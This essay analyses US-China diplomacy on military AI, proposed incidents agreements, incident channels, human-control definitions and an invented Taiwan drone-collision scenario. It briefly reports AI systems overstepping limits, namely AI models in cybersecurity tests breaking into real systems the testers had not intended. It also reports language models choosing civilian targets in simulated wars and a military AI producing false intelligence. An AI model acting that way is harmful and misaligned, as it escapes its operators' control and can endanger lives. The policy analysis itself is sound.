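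On an ordinary day, the intrusion would probably end in a protest. Each government regularly accuses the other of hacking, and neither has gone to war over it. But during a blockade of Taiwan, Chinese commanders might reasonably take the intrusion for the first step of an attack on their fleet.

### Which results apply to systems in service

The Vincennes and Patriot incidents remain the best evidence on automated defenses for ships and air bases, because they involved real crews with real weapons and only minutes to decide. American forces still use both Aegis and the Patriot. The newer versions are better, but crews still have to judge very quickly whether the label on a screen is right.

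The studies of language models apply mainly to planning and intelligence work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defense programs that use language models. Thunderforge, a 2025 project for the commands in the Pacific and Europe, is meant to draft plans and run wargames under human oversight. The paper also lists Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 to suggest courses of action, and versions of Claude and GPT-4o for classified networks. For these uses, the CSIS finding that answers change from one run to the next is more relevant than how often a model launches missiles when playing president.

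In his own experiment, Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 is unusually close to a product on that list, because Defense Llama is built on a closely related model. All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.5 strikes on them per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.9. Scale AI has trained Defense Llama further, so it may behave better or worse than Llama 3.1, and outsiders can't test it.

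The US military already uses such systems in war. According to Keating, American officials said the military widely used both Claude and Maven in the bombing of Iran in 2026. A targeting mistake in that campaign killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab, but it is not clear whether either system played a part. Keating also writes that the general who commands US forces in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT about his decisions.

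One case from that war involved China. On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that a US military AI system had produced false intelligence about a Chinese ship. Biddle (2026) covered the incident under the headline *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, and Keating cites it as a warning that a human in the loop may not be enough. It is one incident, but it involved real forces and an AI system already in use. It resembles the Patriot cases more than Payne's games, because the danger came from false information that reached people who could act on it.

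No public list shows which models the PLA's planning staffs use or how they have modified them. The PLA already uses DeepSeek models in robot dogs, and a DeepSeek model was the least consistent of the eight in the CSIS test. If Chinese officers rely on a similar model, two of them could ask it the same question about an American ship and get different answers.

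## Whether talks survive incidents, 2022 to 2026

The two governments kept talking after CNN's report of September 18, 2026, on the false intelligence about a Chinese ship. That weekend, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks with Washington, in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A few days later, Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit.

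Contact was much more fragile in 2022 and 2023. China cut off military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and the balloon episode the next year delayed efforts to restore them. Contact has since recovered, perhaps because incidents do lasting damage only when leaders already want distance from each other, or because these incidents showed both governments that they needed to talk.

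### Fifteen months without regular military talks

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi landed in Taipei on August 2, 2022. Three days later, China canceled talks between US and Chinese theater commanders, policy talks between the two defense ministries, and maritime safety meetings. It also suspended talks on climate change and the drug trade. China was responding to a trip Pelosi had chosen to make despite Beijing's warnings, not to an accident.

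Biden and Xi began to repair some of the damage to relations when they met in Bali in November 2022. A week later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, at a conference in Cambodia, but the regular military talks did not resume. When the balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Blinken postponed his trip to Beijing. China had already stopped the regular military talks, so the balloon did not interrupt them.

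When Blinken finally reached Beijing in June 2023, he asked China to reopen the military channels, and it refused. By then China was objecting to American sanctions on Li Shangfu, who had replaced Wei as defense minister. The United States had imposed them in 2018 because Li's department bought Russian weapons. Earlier that month, Li had turned down a meeting with Austin in Singapore, though the two men shook hands at dinner.

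Biden and Xi ended the freeze in November 2023, when they met in the San Francisco area and agreed to restart the military talks and open government talks on AI. The two countries' top generals spoke by video in December, and defense officials met in Washington in January 2024. In May, Austin met in Singapore with Dong Jun, China's third defense minister in three years.

Neither government had changed its position on the balloon or on Taiwan. Washington had not lifted its sanctions on Li, but they were no longer an obstacle to talks because Xi had removed him as defense minister three weeks before the summit.

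### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

The AI talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans raised what they called China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round before Biden left office.

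That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but it kept the military channels open. Admiral Paparo and General Wu held their video call two months later.

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account of the meeting included the same commitment. Both governments also called for prudence in developing military AI. The United States had already adopted the nuclear policy in 2022, so the new element was Xi's agreement.

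The commitment covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If software mistook sunlit clouds for missiles and a president ordered a strike in response, a person would still have made the decision. It doesn't cover conventional weapons or the warning systems that inform a leader. Neither government offered the other a way to check that it was keeping its word.

Within days, Dong refused to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reports that China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. In late October, Washington had approved the sale of radars and air-defense systems worth up to about $2 billion. A senior American defense official doubted that this was the real reason, noting that China had previously given others, including sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit.

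Xi had been willing to meet Biden that same week, and the two militaries held their yearly maritime safety talks that month. Austin had only two months left in office, so Beijing lost little by refusing him. American officials considered regular contact important, but they also told Robertson that the meetings themselves accomplish little.

### A tariff war and a truce

Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 tested whether military talks could survive a trade war. Delegations still met in Shanghai on April 2 and 3 to discuss maritime safety, just as Trump announced new tariffs. Within two weeks, American duties on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent.

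Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea on October 30. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. The next day, Dong met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in Malaysia. Hegseth announced afterward that the two countries would set up military channels to calm disputes, although they already had several.

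In December 2025, the Trump administration approved about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, more than five times the value of the sales China had objected to the year before. China sanctioned American defense companies and held large exercises around the island. Trump still visited Beijing in May 2026, and delegations from the two navies met in Hawaii two weeks later. The larger package did no more damage to talks than the smaller one, which suggests that arms sales alone do not determine whether China will talk.

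### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump's visit from May 13 to 15 produced a new slogan, a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Xi gave "strategic stability" a much broader meaning than nuclear theorists do. According to China Daily's *Chinese, U.S. presidents agree on new vision for bilateral ties* (2026), he defined it as stability based mainly on cooperation, with moderate competition, manageable differences and the promise of peace. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) adopts the slogan and adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

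Xi's definition could cover trade, Taiwan and almost anything else. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account includes a warning that Washington must handle Taiwan with extra caution. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce, prevent new tariffs and export controls, and gain time. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful about AI and argued that the meeting had moved the subject into more practical dialogue.

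Officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry mentioned it briefly at a press conference, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The presidents then met in Washington, where they agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

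The two governments published different descriptions of the agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", puts the next exchange in November, and describes a channel for "AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November" and a channel for "SI incidents".

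The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted the term. China's English text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's English account of Xi's November remarks.

The word "superintelligence" could affect which incidents the channel covers. Researchers generally use it for a system far more capable than people. If officials used it in that sense, the channel would cover an advanced model that escaped its developers but not the much simpler software that misidentified two friendly jets in 2003. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so it may not intend that limit. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

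The September agreement was also modest. Lonergan points out that it has no means of enforcement or verification and doesn't restrict either country's AI development, so she treats it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

In a separate promise, the one most relevant to a collision at sea, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) attributes the memorandum to China's foreign ministry and describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) had already reported before the summit that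 the two sides were discussing better channels.

### Military talks in November

The US and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3. The Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia led the American side, and a senior colonel from the PLA's office for international cooperation led the Chinese side. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides discussed more channels and faster ways to communicate.

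Ten days later, Global Times (2026) published the Chinese defense ministry's account, which describes talks on carrying out what the presidents had agreed and on avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". When a reporter asked whether Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific would soon visit China, the spokesman neither confirmed nor denied it.

The Pentagon calls this an annual meeting. The group first met in October 2020, so this would be the seventh if it had met every year, but China counts it as the fourth. The two governments may count meetings differently. If they don't, the group has missed three annual meetings.

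Naval delegations then met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. They reviewed how well crews had followed the 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for a working group in 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In early September, China's defense ministry had announced that the general in charge of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, had attended a conference in Canada that the US Pacific Command helped host. His delegation met American representatives there.

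### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this very important. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording leaves unclear which military decisions the agreement covers. In the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

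A rule covering "any military decisions" might stop a warship's crew from setting the Phalanx gun to fire automatically, which American policy allows. A rule covering only major operations would not affect the gun, and it would change little, since neither military is known to let software start a major operation. The narrower reading is therefore more likely, but it would not have prevented the accidental shooting in the hypothetical encounter near the reef.

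China's published account of the meeting does not confirm the agreement Bessent described. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's view rather than something both leaders agreed on.

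The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text they issued, which promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI.

Bessent's account of what the leaders said is one official's description in a television interview, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same commitment. He may well be right, because China has officially favored human control over weapons since at least 2021, so Xi would have had little reason to object. But until both governments publish matching text, an American commander can't know which Chinese weapons the agreement covers, or whether the PLA has received any order about it.

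### Which promises the governments have kept

By early December 2026, there was little public evidence that officials had carried out the main promises from September.

| Promise | Latest public information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An AI exchange in November | Talks still due on November 17 | Unconfirmed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed in principle, with no published procedures | No evidence that it operates |
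| A memorandum on military crises | Negotiations still under way in mid-November | No report of a signing |

Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the exchange as due. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session on AI. Officials may have held one without announcing it, or they may count the presidents' conversation as meeting the deadline.

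The incident channel also seems unfinished. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, but a report on the same speech by the broadcaster Phoenix Television (凤凰网), *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), describes it as something the United States hopes to build with China. EconoTimes adds that public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

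The memorandum on military crises may have stalled in Washington. In mid-November, the Russian magazine Profile (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration had slowed the talks, although negotiators hoped to finish before Shenzhen. On November 20, Global Times listed recent contacts between the two militaries as evidence of progress but didn't mention a signing, which would have been the best example. It also reported that Xi called at the three-way summit for "establishing" crisis communication mechanisms, which suggests he considered the work incomplete.

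Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and could sign the memorandum there.

### Why contact recovered

If incidents do lasting damage only when leaders want distance, similar events should have different effects at different times. Two accusations of Chinese spying fit this pattern. In February 2023, the balloon led Blinken to postpone his trip. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, but the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi went ahead, and Bessent said the matter didn't come up. The US Commerce Department had also tightened restrictions on AI chips three days before the meeting, but the two presidents still made a show of friendship that included a brief hug, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

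The comparison is imperfect, because millions of Americans could watch the balloon pass overhead. But the arms sales to Taiwan support the same conclusion. China refused a ministers' meeting over arms sales in 2024, but received Trump in Beijing five months after a larger package.

There is separate evidence that leaders wanted calm in 2026, so the claim does not depend on the circular argument that they wanted calm because they stayed calm. CSIS's analysis in May described the Chinese government as having economic problems and wanting to avoid new tariffs. Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers, and a consultant quoted by Ng thought such a deal could help him politically after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

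The balloon episode is harder to explain by leaders' willingness to talk. Biden and Xi had agreed in Bali to rebuild contact, and both governments had planned Blinken's visit, but the balloon still disrupted high-level diplomacy for more than four months. Leaders who want to talk may be unable, at least for a while, to ignore an incident that has angered the public.

The events of 2022 and 2023 don't fit well with the idea that incidents taught both sides to talk. Many of the risky intercepts the Pentagon counted happened while China was refusing regular military talks. If danger were enough to persuade Beijing, it should have reopened the talks before November 2023. American officials already thought the talks were necessary and had been asking for them all along.

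Incidents may have encouraged talks on AI. The 2024 Geneva talks produced no channel for incidents. By September 2026, both governments had seen American AI models break into real computer systems, and CNN had reported the false intelligence about a Chinese ship. The two governments then agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The timing suggests that the incidents led to the agreement but doesn't prove it, since trade negotiators also wanted results to announce at the summit.

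The leaders' desire for calm explains better than the incidents why officials are meeting again, though the incidents probably influenced what they discuss. The recovery is therefore less secure than it looks from the number of meetings. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that does not cover their successors. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, sees the working groups as an attempt to make the stability more durable. The groups have not yet had to handle an incident like the EP-3 collision in 2001.

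### AI talks run by economic officials

Diplomats and security officials led the AI dialogue in Geneva, but Bessent and He Lifeng, who negotiate tariffs, now lead it as part of the trade talks. Their teams had met for eight rounds by September, so they know each other and have strong reasons to take each other's calls. If China's defense minister refused another call from the Pentagon, Bessent might still be able to reach He Lifeng.

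The arrangement suits a commercial accident, such as an American company's model breaking into a Chinese bank, better than a military one. If an American drone boat lost its radio link at night and rammed a Chinese coast guard ship, the Pentagon would know first. To use the AI channel, its officials would have to explain the fault to the White House and the Treasury, which would contact He's office. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the PLA, so the message would then have to go up to Xi's staff and down to the commander near the reef. Each office could delay the message or leave out a detail the commander needed.

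Military officers may also be unwilling to describe a weapon's software fault to economic officials, let alone to a rival government. A channel tied to trade could weaken when trade relations worsen. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and a new tariff fight could make either side less willing to continue the AI talks. The maritime safety talks continued during the tariff war in April 2025, but they were not part of the trade negotiations.

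The economic officials who are discussing AI do not control the weapons. The two defense ministries are better placed to handle a drone accident, because they can reach the commanders involved. Their officials are discussing collisions, but none of the published accounts of their November meetings mentions AI software, which might cause one.

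## Agreements that could keep an AI accident from becoming a crisis

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other so often that in 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for close encounters. Researchers have based several proposals for military AI on those rules. Other proposals would create a channel for reporting AI accidents, keep AI away from nuclear weapons, define human control, or have both militaries test their software in the same way. None of the proposals would limit how many AI systems either country builds.

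Some of these measures would make accidents less likely, while others would limit the damage. Melanie Sisson draws this distinction in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* but finds no accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI accident is. Governments will therefore have to set priorities without reliable estimates. The Brookings Institution in Washington, where Sisson works, has held unofficial talks on military AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019.

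### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

On two consecutive days in May 1967, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. None of these incidents led to a fight, but both navies wanted fewer of them, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on May 25, 1972.

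Under the agreement, crews had to follow the international collision rules, and a ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid hitting it. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots could not stage mock attacks on ships or drop objects near them. Captains used agreed signals to announce their maneuvers, and each navy gave several days' notice of exercises that could endanger others. After a collision, the navies exchanged information through their naval attachés, and officers met every year to review incidents. Both navies could still sail where they had before.

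CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by the former submarine officer Thomas Shugart, finds that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Relations between Washington and Moscow also improved in the early 1970s, which may explain part of the decline. In the 1980s, Soviet crews again deliberately bumped American ships, including two warships in February 1988 in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed. Both sides knew the rules, but Moscow wanted the Americans to leave, and the agreement had never settled who could sail there.

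Agreements can limit a fight even when they fail to prevent it. India and China have several agreements that restrict weapons along their disputed border. When their soldiers fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs instead of guns, which according to CNAS may have kept the number of deaths down.

### Rules for ships and aircraft without crews

On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone was lost. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) notes that the pilot's maneuvers would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Better rules might not have saved it, since the Russian pilot was harassing it deliberately. But the case shows that rules written for crewed aircraft can fail to cover the drones replacing them.

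In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to fill this gap. Governments would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces, share some information about where they send them, and set up a way for the militaries to consult after an incident. The agreement would address both machines that behave unpredictably and crews who misread what a machine is doing.

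One possible rule is that an autonomous weapon may fire only after someone has fired at it. If both sides followed it, a drone that mistook a sharp turn for an attack would hold its fire, and two faulty drones could meet without a battle. Horowitz and Scharre want rules that each side has its own reasons to keep. They note that submarine crews in the First World War could not obey the old rules for attacking merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves, so the rules collapsed. Each side would have reason to keep the return-fire rule on an ordinary patrol, but perhaps not in a crisis, when the fleet that shoots first may win.

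Shugart's proposals for CNAS are more practical. Under them, the United States and China would extend their 2014 rules for encounters to uncrewed vessels and provide radio frequencies on which a ship's crew could reach a drone's operators. Neither side would blind the sensors that the other's drones use to avoid collisions, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Drones would also signal when their operators had lost control of them. Ships that can't maneuver already show two red lights, one above the other, and a drone's software could switch on a similar signal when it detected a fault.

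Other ideas look weaker. A drone could carry a light or a painted mark that showed how autonomous it was, but even operators have misunderstood what their own machines would do, and a rival's crew would know less. Governments could also agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain waters. This would help most in disputed waters, but agreement would be hardest to reach there because staying out can look like giving up a claim.

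An agreement is harder today than it was in 1972. Nobody can see a change in a drone's software the way a Soviet captain could see an American gun turret turn toward him. American and Soviet ships also followed each other around the world, so both navies gained from safer encounters. American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China, which is one reason Beijing suspects that safety rules mainly help the United States. The United States and China also already have rules much like those of 1972, and these have not stopped dangerous encounters between crews.

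There is some Chinese interest, however. Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the PLA, cited the 1972 agreement in a 2020 article that called for confidence-building measures on military AI. Horowitz thinks an agreement could grow out of the existing maritime safety talks. Shugart wants the United States and its allies to adopt the rules alone if China refuses, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Chinese captains could then at least learn what to expect from American drones.

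### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but the two governments had published no procedures for it by early December. The channel would let either side correct a misreading before the other acts on it. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, a summary of an essay by Lauren Kahn, argues that governments will need such a framework because accidents with autonomous systems are inevitable.

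Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries most about cyberspace, where defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other side might mistake the response for an attack. Over the hotline, a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last option matters because engineers may need days to find a fault, while a commander may have to decide how to respond within an hour.

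The two sides would first have to agree on what to report. If they had 2,000 drones at sea between them and each lost its radio link once a month, duty officers would receive about 67 notices a day and soon stop reading them. A rule that covered only drones within ten miles of the other side's ships would produce far fewer notices. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, suggests in a response to Sisson that the two governments begin with a shared list of the ways AI systems fail. He also wants procedures for checking that a message is real, because AI can now imitate a general's voice.

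Officers would also need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. If duty officers exchanged a test message every week, they could at least notice a sudden silence, and they would have handled other messages before a real one arrived.

### Limits on AI in nuclear systems

The 2024 Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sisson and Jiang proposed broader limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its most important infrastructure. Jiang would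 bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and health care. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

The rules on cyberattacks address an accident that the 2024 statement doesn't cover. Suppose an American AI program searching for weaknesses in a Chinese military network strays into a system that carries nuclear orders. Chinese engineers who found it might think that Washington was preparing a first strike. This wouldn't break the 2024 commitment, because no AI would have decided to use a nuclear weapon.

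A rule that a human must start the attack might not prevent this. In 2026, people started cybersecurity tests in which AI models broke into real companies' systems, which the testers had not intended. A stronger rule would require a person to approve each network the program enters. Kahl prefers a simpler pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3 at all. Under that pledge, neither government could defend an AI intrusion by saying an officer had approved it.

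Either rule protects only the systems that an attacker knows to be nuclear, and China keeps many of its nuclear systems secret. It could give the United States a list of networks to avoid, but the list would also be useful to an attacker. A limited list of the best-known command centers would reveal less and still protect the places where an intrusion would be most alarming.

The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would probably change the least. AI Frontiers points out that China already gives launch authority only to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping. The ban would still rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated version called Perimeter. A government that feared a surprise attack might want such a system, so agreeing to the ban in calmer times could be worthwhile.

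### What counts as human control

American and Chinese officials both say that humans should control military AI, but they may not mean the same thing. China's account of the September 2026 summit, quoted by Lonergan, says that "AI must be kept under human control". American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander can sometimes meet that standard by deciding when to switch a weapon on. China's 2022 working paper in Geneva defined unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. One of their features was that nobody could stop them once they had started, and few armed forces would want such a weapon.

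Many supporters of stricter rules prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the Pentagon to adopt it. Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to share a definition so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* reports that the United States, China and Russia have not agreed on a definition. The American and Chinese experts in the Brookings talks wrote separate lists of definitions so that each team would know what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Governments would still have to resolve any disagreements such lists reveal.

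Critics object that a person may approve a machine's output without a real chance to check it. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the officer can check only 12 of them and must approve the other 68 without a proper check. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval just before a strike comes far too late. By then, software has usually chosen which objects the officer sees and how dangerous they look.

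Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings talks, makes a similar complaint in his response to Sisson. He writes that in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval, and that governments should have to demonstrate that humans are really in control. He would allow more autonomy in logistics and some surveillance than in nuclear command or the selection of human targets.

A useful definition would therefore have to specify what the person can see, how long they have, how many decisions they make in an hour and whether they can stop the weapon afterward. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want governments to set out the degree of control in nuclear systems and which kinds of AI they will keep out of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command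 and Control*, a leader who plans to launch before enemy missiles land may have only minutes to decide, but in other cases leaders could have days or weeks.

Ship defenses are the hardest case. If a definition required even one minute of human checking, a crew could not use the Phalanx gun against a missile that was 20 seconds away. Governments could instead treat switching the gun to automatic as the human decision, and limit where and for how long a crew may leave it on. A captain might then have to keep the gun on manual while harmless boats were close by, which would lower the risk of killing someone by mistake but raise the risk from a surprise missile.

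### Common tests and the Political Declaration

Common tests would address the risk that a military puts software into service too early. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their testing principles and written procedures, but not their code. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed international standards for testing military AI. A common test for software that advises commanders could also measure escalation. Each military would run its models through the same invented crises and count how often the models recommended force.

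Language models' answers vary from run to run and with their instructions, so both sides would have to run each scenario the same number of times and test each model with the instructions officers give it. They would also have to include scenarios with deadlines. If each government wrote half of the scenarios and kept some secret until the test, developers would find it harder to train a model just to pass. The governments could keep the scores private and still learn something about their own systems.

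Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that better tests could also help a rival build better weapons. That risk depends on the system. Washington has good reason to want Chinese missile-warning software to work well, since a false alarm could kill Americans, but much less reason to help China improve a drone built to attack American ships. Warning and navigation software would therefore be a sensible place to start.

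The broadest commitment on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States introduced in February 2023. Countries that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its service life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage before other countries joined.

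Thirty other countries had endorsed the declaration by November 2023, according to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. More recently, Horowitz gives a total of sixty, while CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) counts 54 besides the United States. The endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. China proposed its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The declaration might still prevent some accidents by improving American and allied systems, but it gives an American captain no assurance about how a Chinese drone will behave.

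Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations' disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He suggested that the United States and China instead agree not to cross certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define.

### A collision near Taiwan, hour by hour

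An invented case shows what some of these measures could change. During a week of large Chinese exercises, the US Navy has six uncrewed patrol vessels southwest of Taiwan. They are unarmed, use the same navigation software and can sail for days without a radio link. At 1:40 a.m., one loses its link. At 2:00, it turns across the path of a Chinese navy patrol ship and hits it, throwing three sailors into the sea. Two die. The Americans can't explain the turn without the data log aboard the vessel, which Chinese ships have surrounded.

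Suppose first that the two sides have no measures in place. The Chinese captain reports that an American vessel has rammed him in the dark. By 3:00, his superiors have allowed nearby ships to fire on any American drone that comes within three miles. The American operators often lose contact with their vessels, so they don't realize what has happened until 3:30, when they overhear Chinese rescue calls. Nobody thinks to stop the other five vessels, which seem to be working normally. At 4:00, one of them follows its planned route toward the rescue boats, and a Chinese frigate sinks it.

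The Pentagon sees the sinking as an attack and sends a destroyer to protect the remaining vessels and recover the log. At 8:00, Beijing accuses the United States of deliberate ramming. American officials say they don't know the cause, which sounds evasive. By 2:00 p.m., the destroyer faces three Chinese warships around the damaged vessel. The collision was an accident, but people chose to sink the second vessel and send the destroyer.

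If the Pentagon has a hotline in the same scenario, it asks for an urgent call at 3:30, but as in 2023, no call takes place. The frigate still sinks the second vessel at 4:00, because its captain has heard nothing from the Americans. Officials in Washington delay a public statement for three hours, hoping Beijing will call. When nobody does, they conclude that China's leaders approved the sinking, although the duty officer in Beijing is still waiting for permission to speak.

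In the third version, the two militaries have agreed on a notification procedure. If operators lose contact with a drone within ten miles of the other side's ships, they have 30 minutes to send a short written notice to a duty desk and read it on the radio channel ships use for safety calls. They can write "cause unknown". They must also stop nearby drones that use the same software. The duty desk's computer confirms receipt automatically, so no Chinese official needs permission to reply.

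The notice goes out at 2:10, before the Americans know about the collision. The Chinese captain hears on his radio that the operators have lost control of an unarmed vessel and are stopping five others. Four stop at once, and the fifth stops at 2:50 when its link improves. His superiors may still allow their ships to fire, but no drone comes within three miles. The table shows what each measure changes.

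| Time | No measures | Unanswered channel | Notification procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Drone hits patrol ship | No change | No change |
| 2:10 | Chinese captain suspects an attack | No change | **Changed:** he hears that the operators have lost control |
| 3:00 | Chinese ships may fire on drones | No change | May not change |
| 4:00 | Frigate sinks a second drone | No change | **Changed:** the drone has already stopped |
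| 5:00 | Pentagon sends a destroyer | No change | **Changed:** there is no sinking to answer |
| 8:00 | Beijing alleges deliberate ramming | **Worse:** Washington has delayed its statement and misread the silence | **Partly changed:** Beijing may still allege it, but has an earlier notice |
| 14:00 | Warships face each other around the log | No change | **Partly changed:** fewer warships, but both sides still want the log |
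| Later days | Leaders respond to two deaths and an unknown cause | No change | No change |

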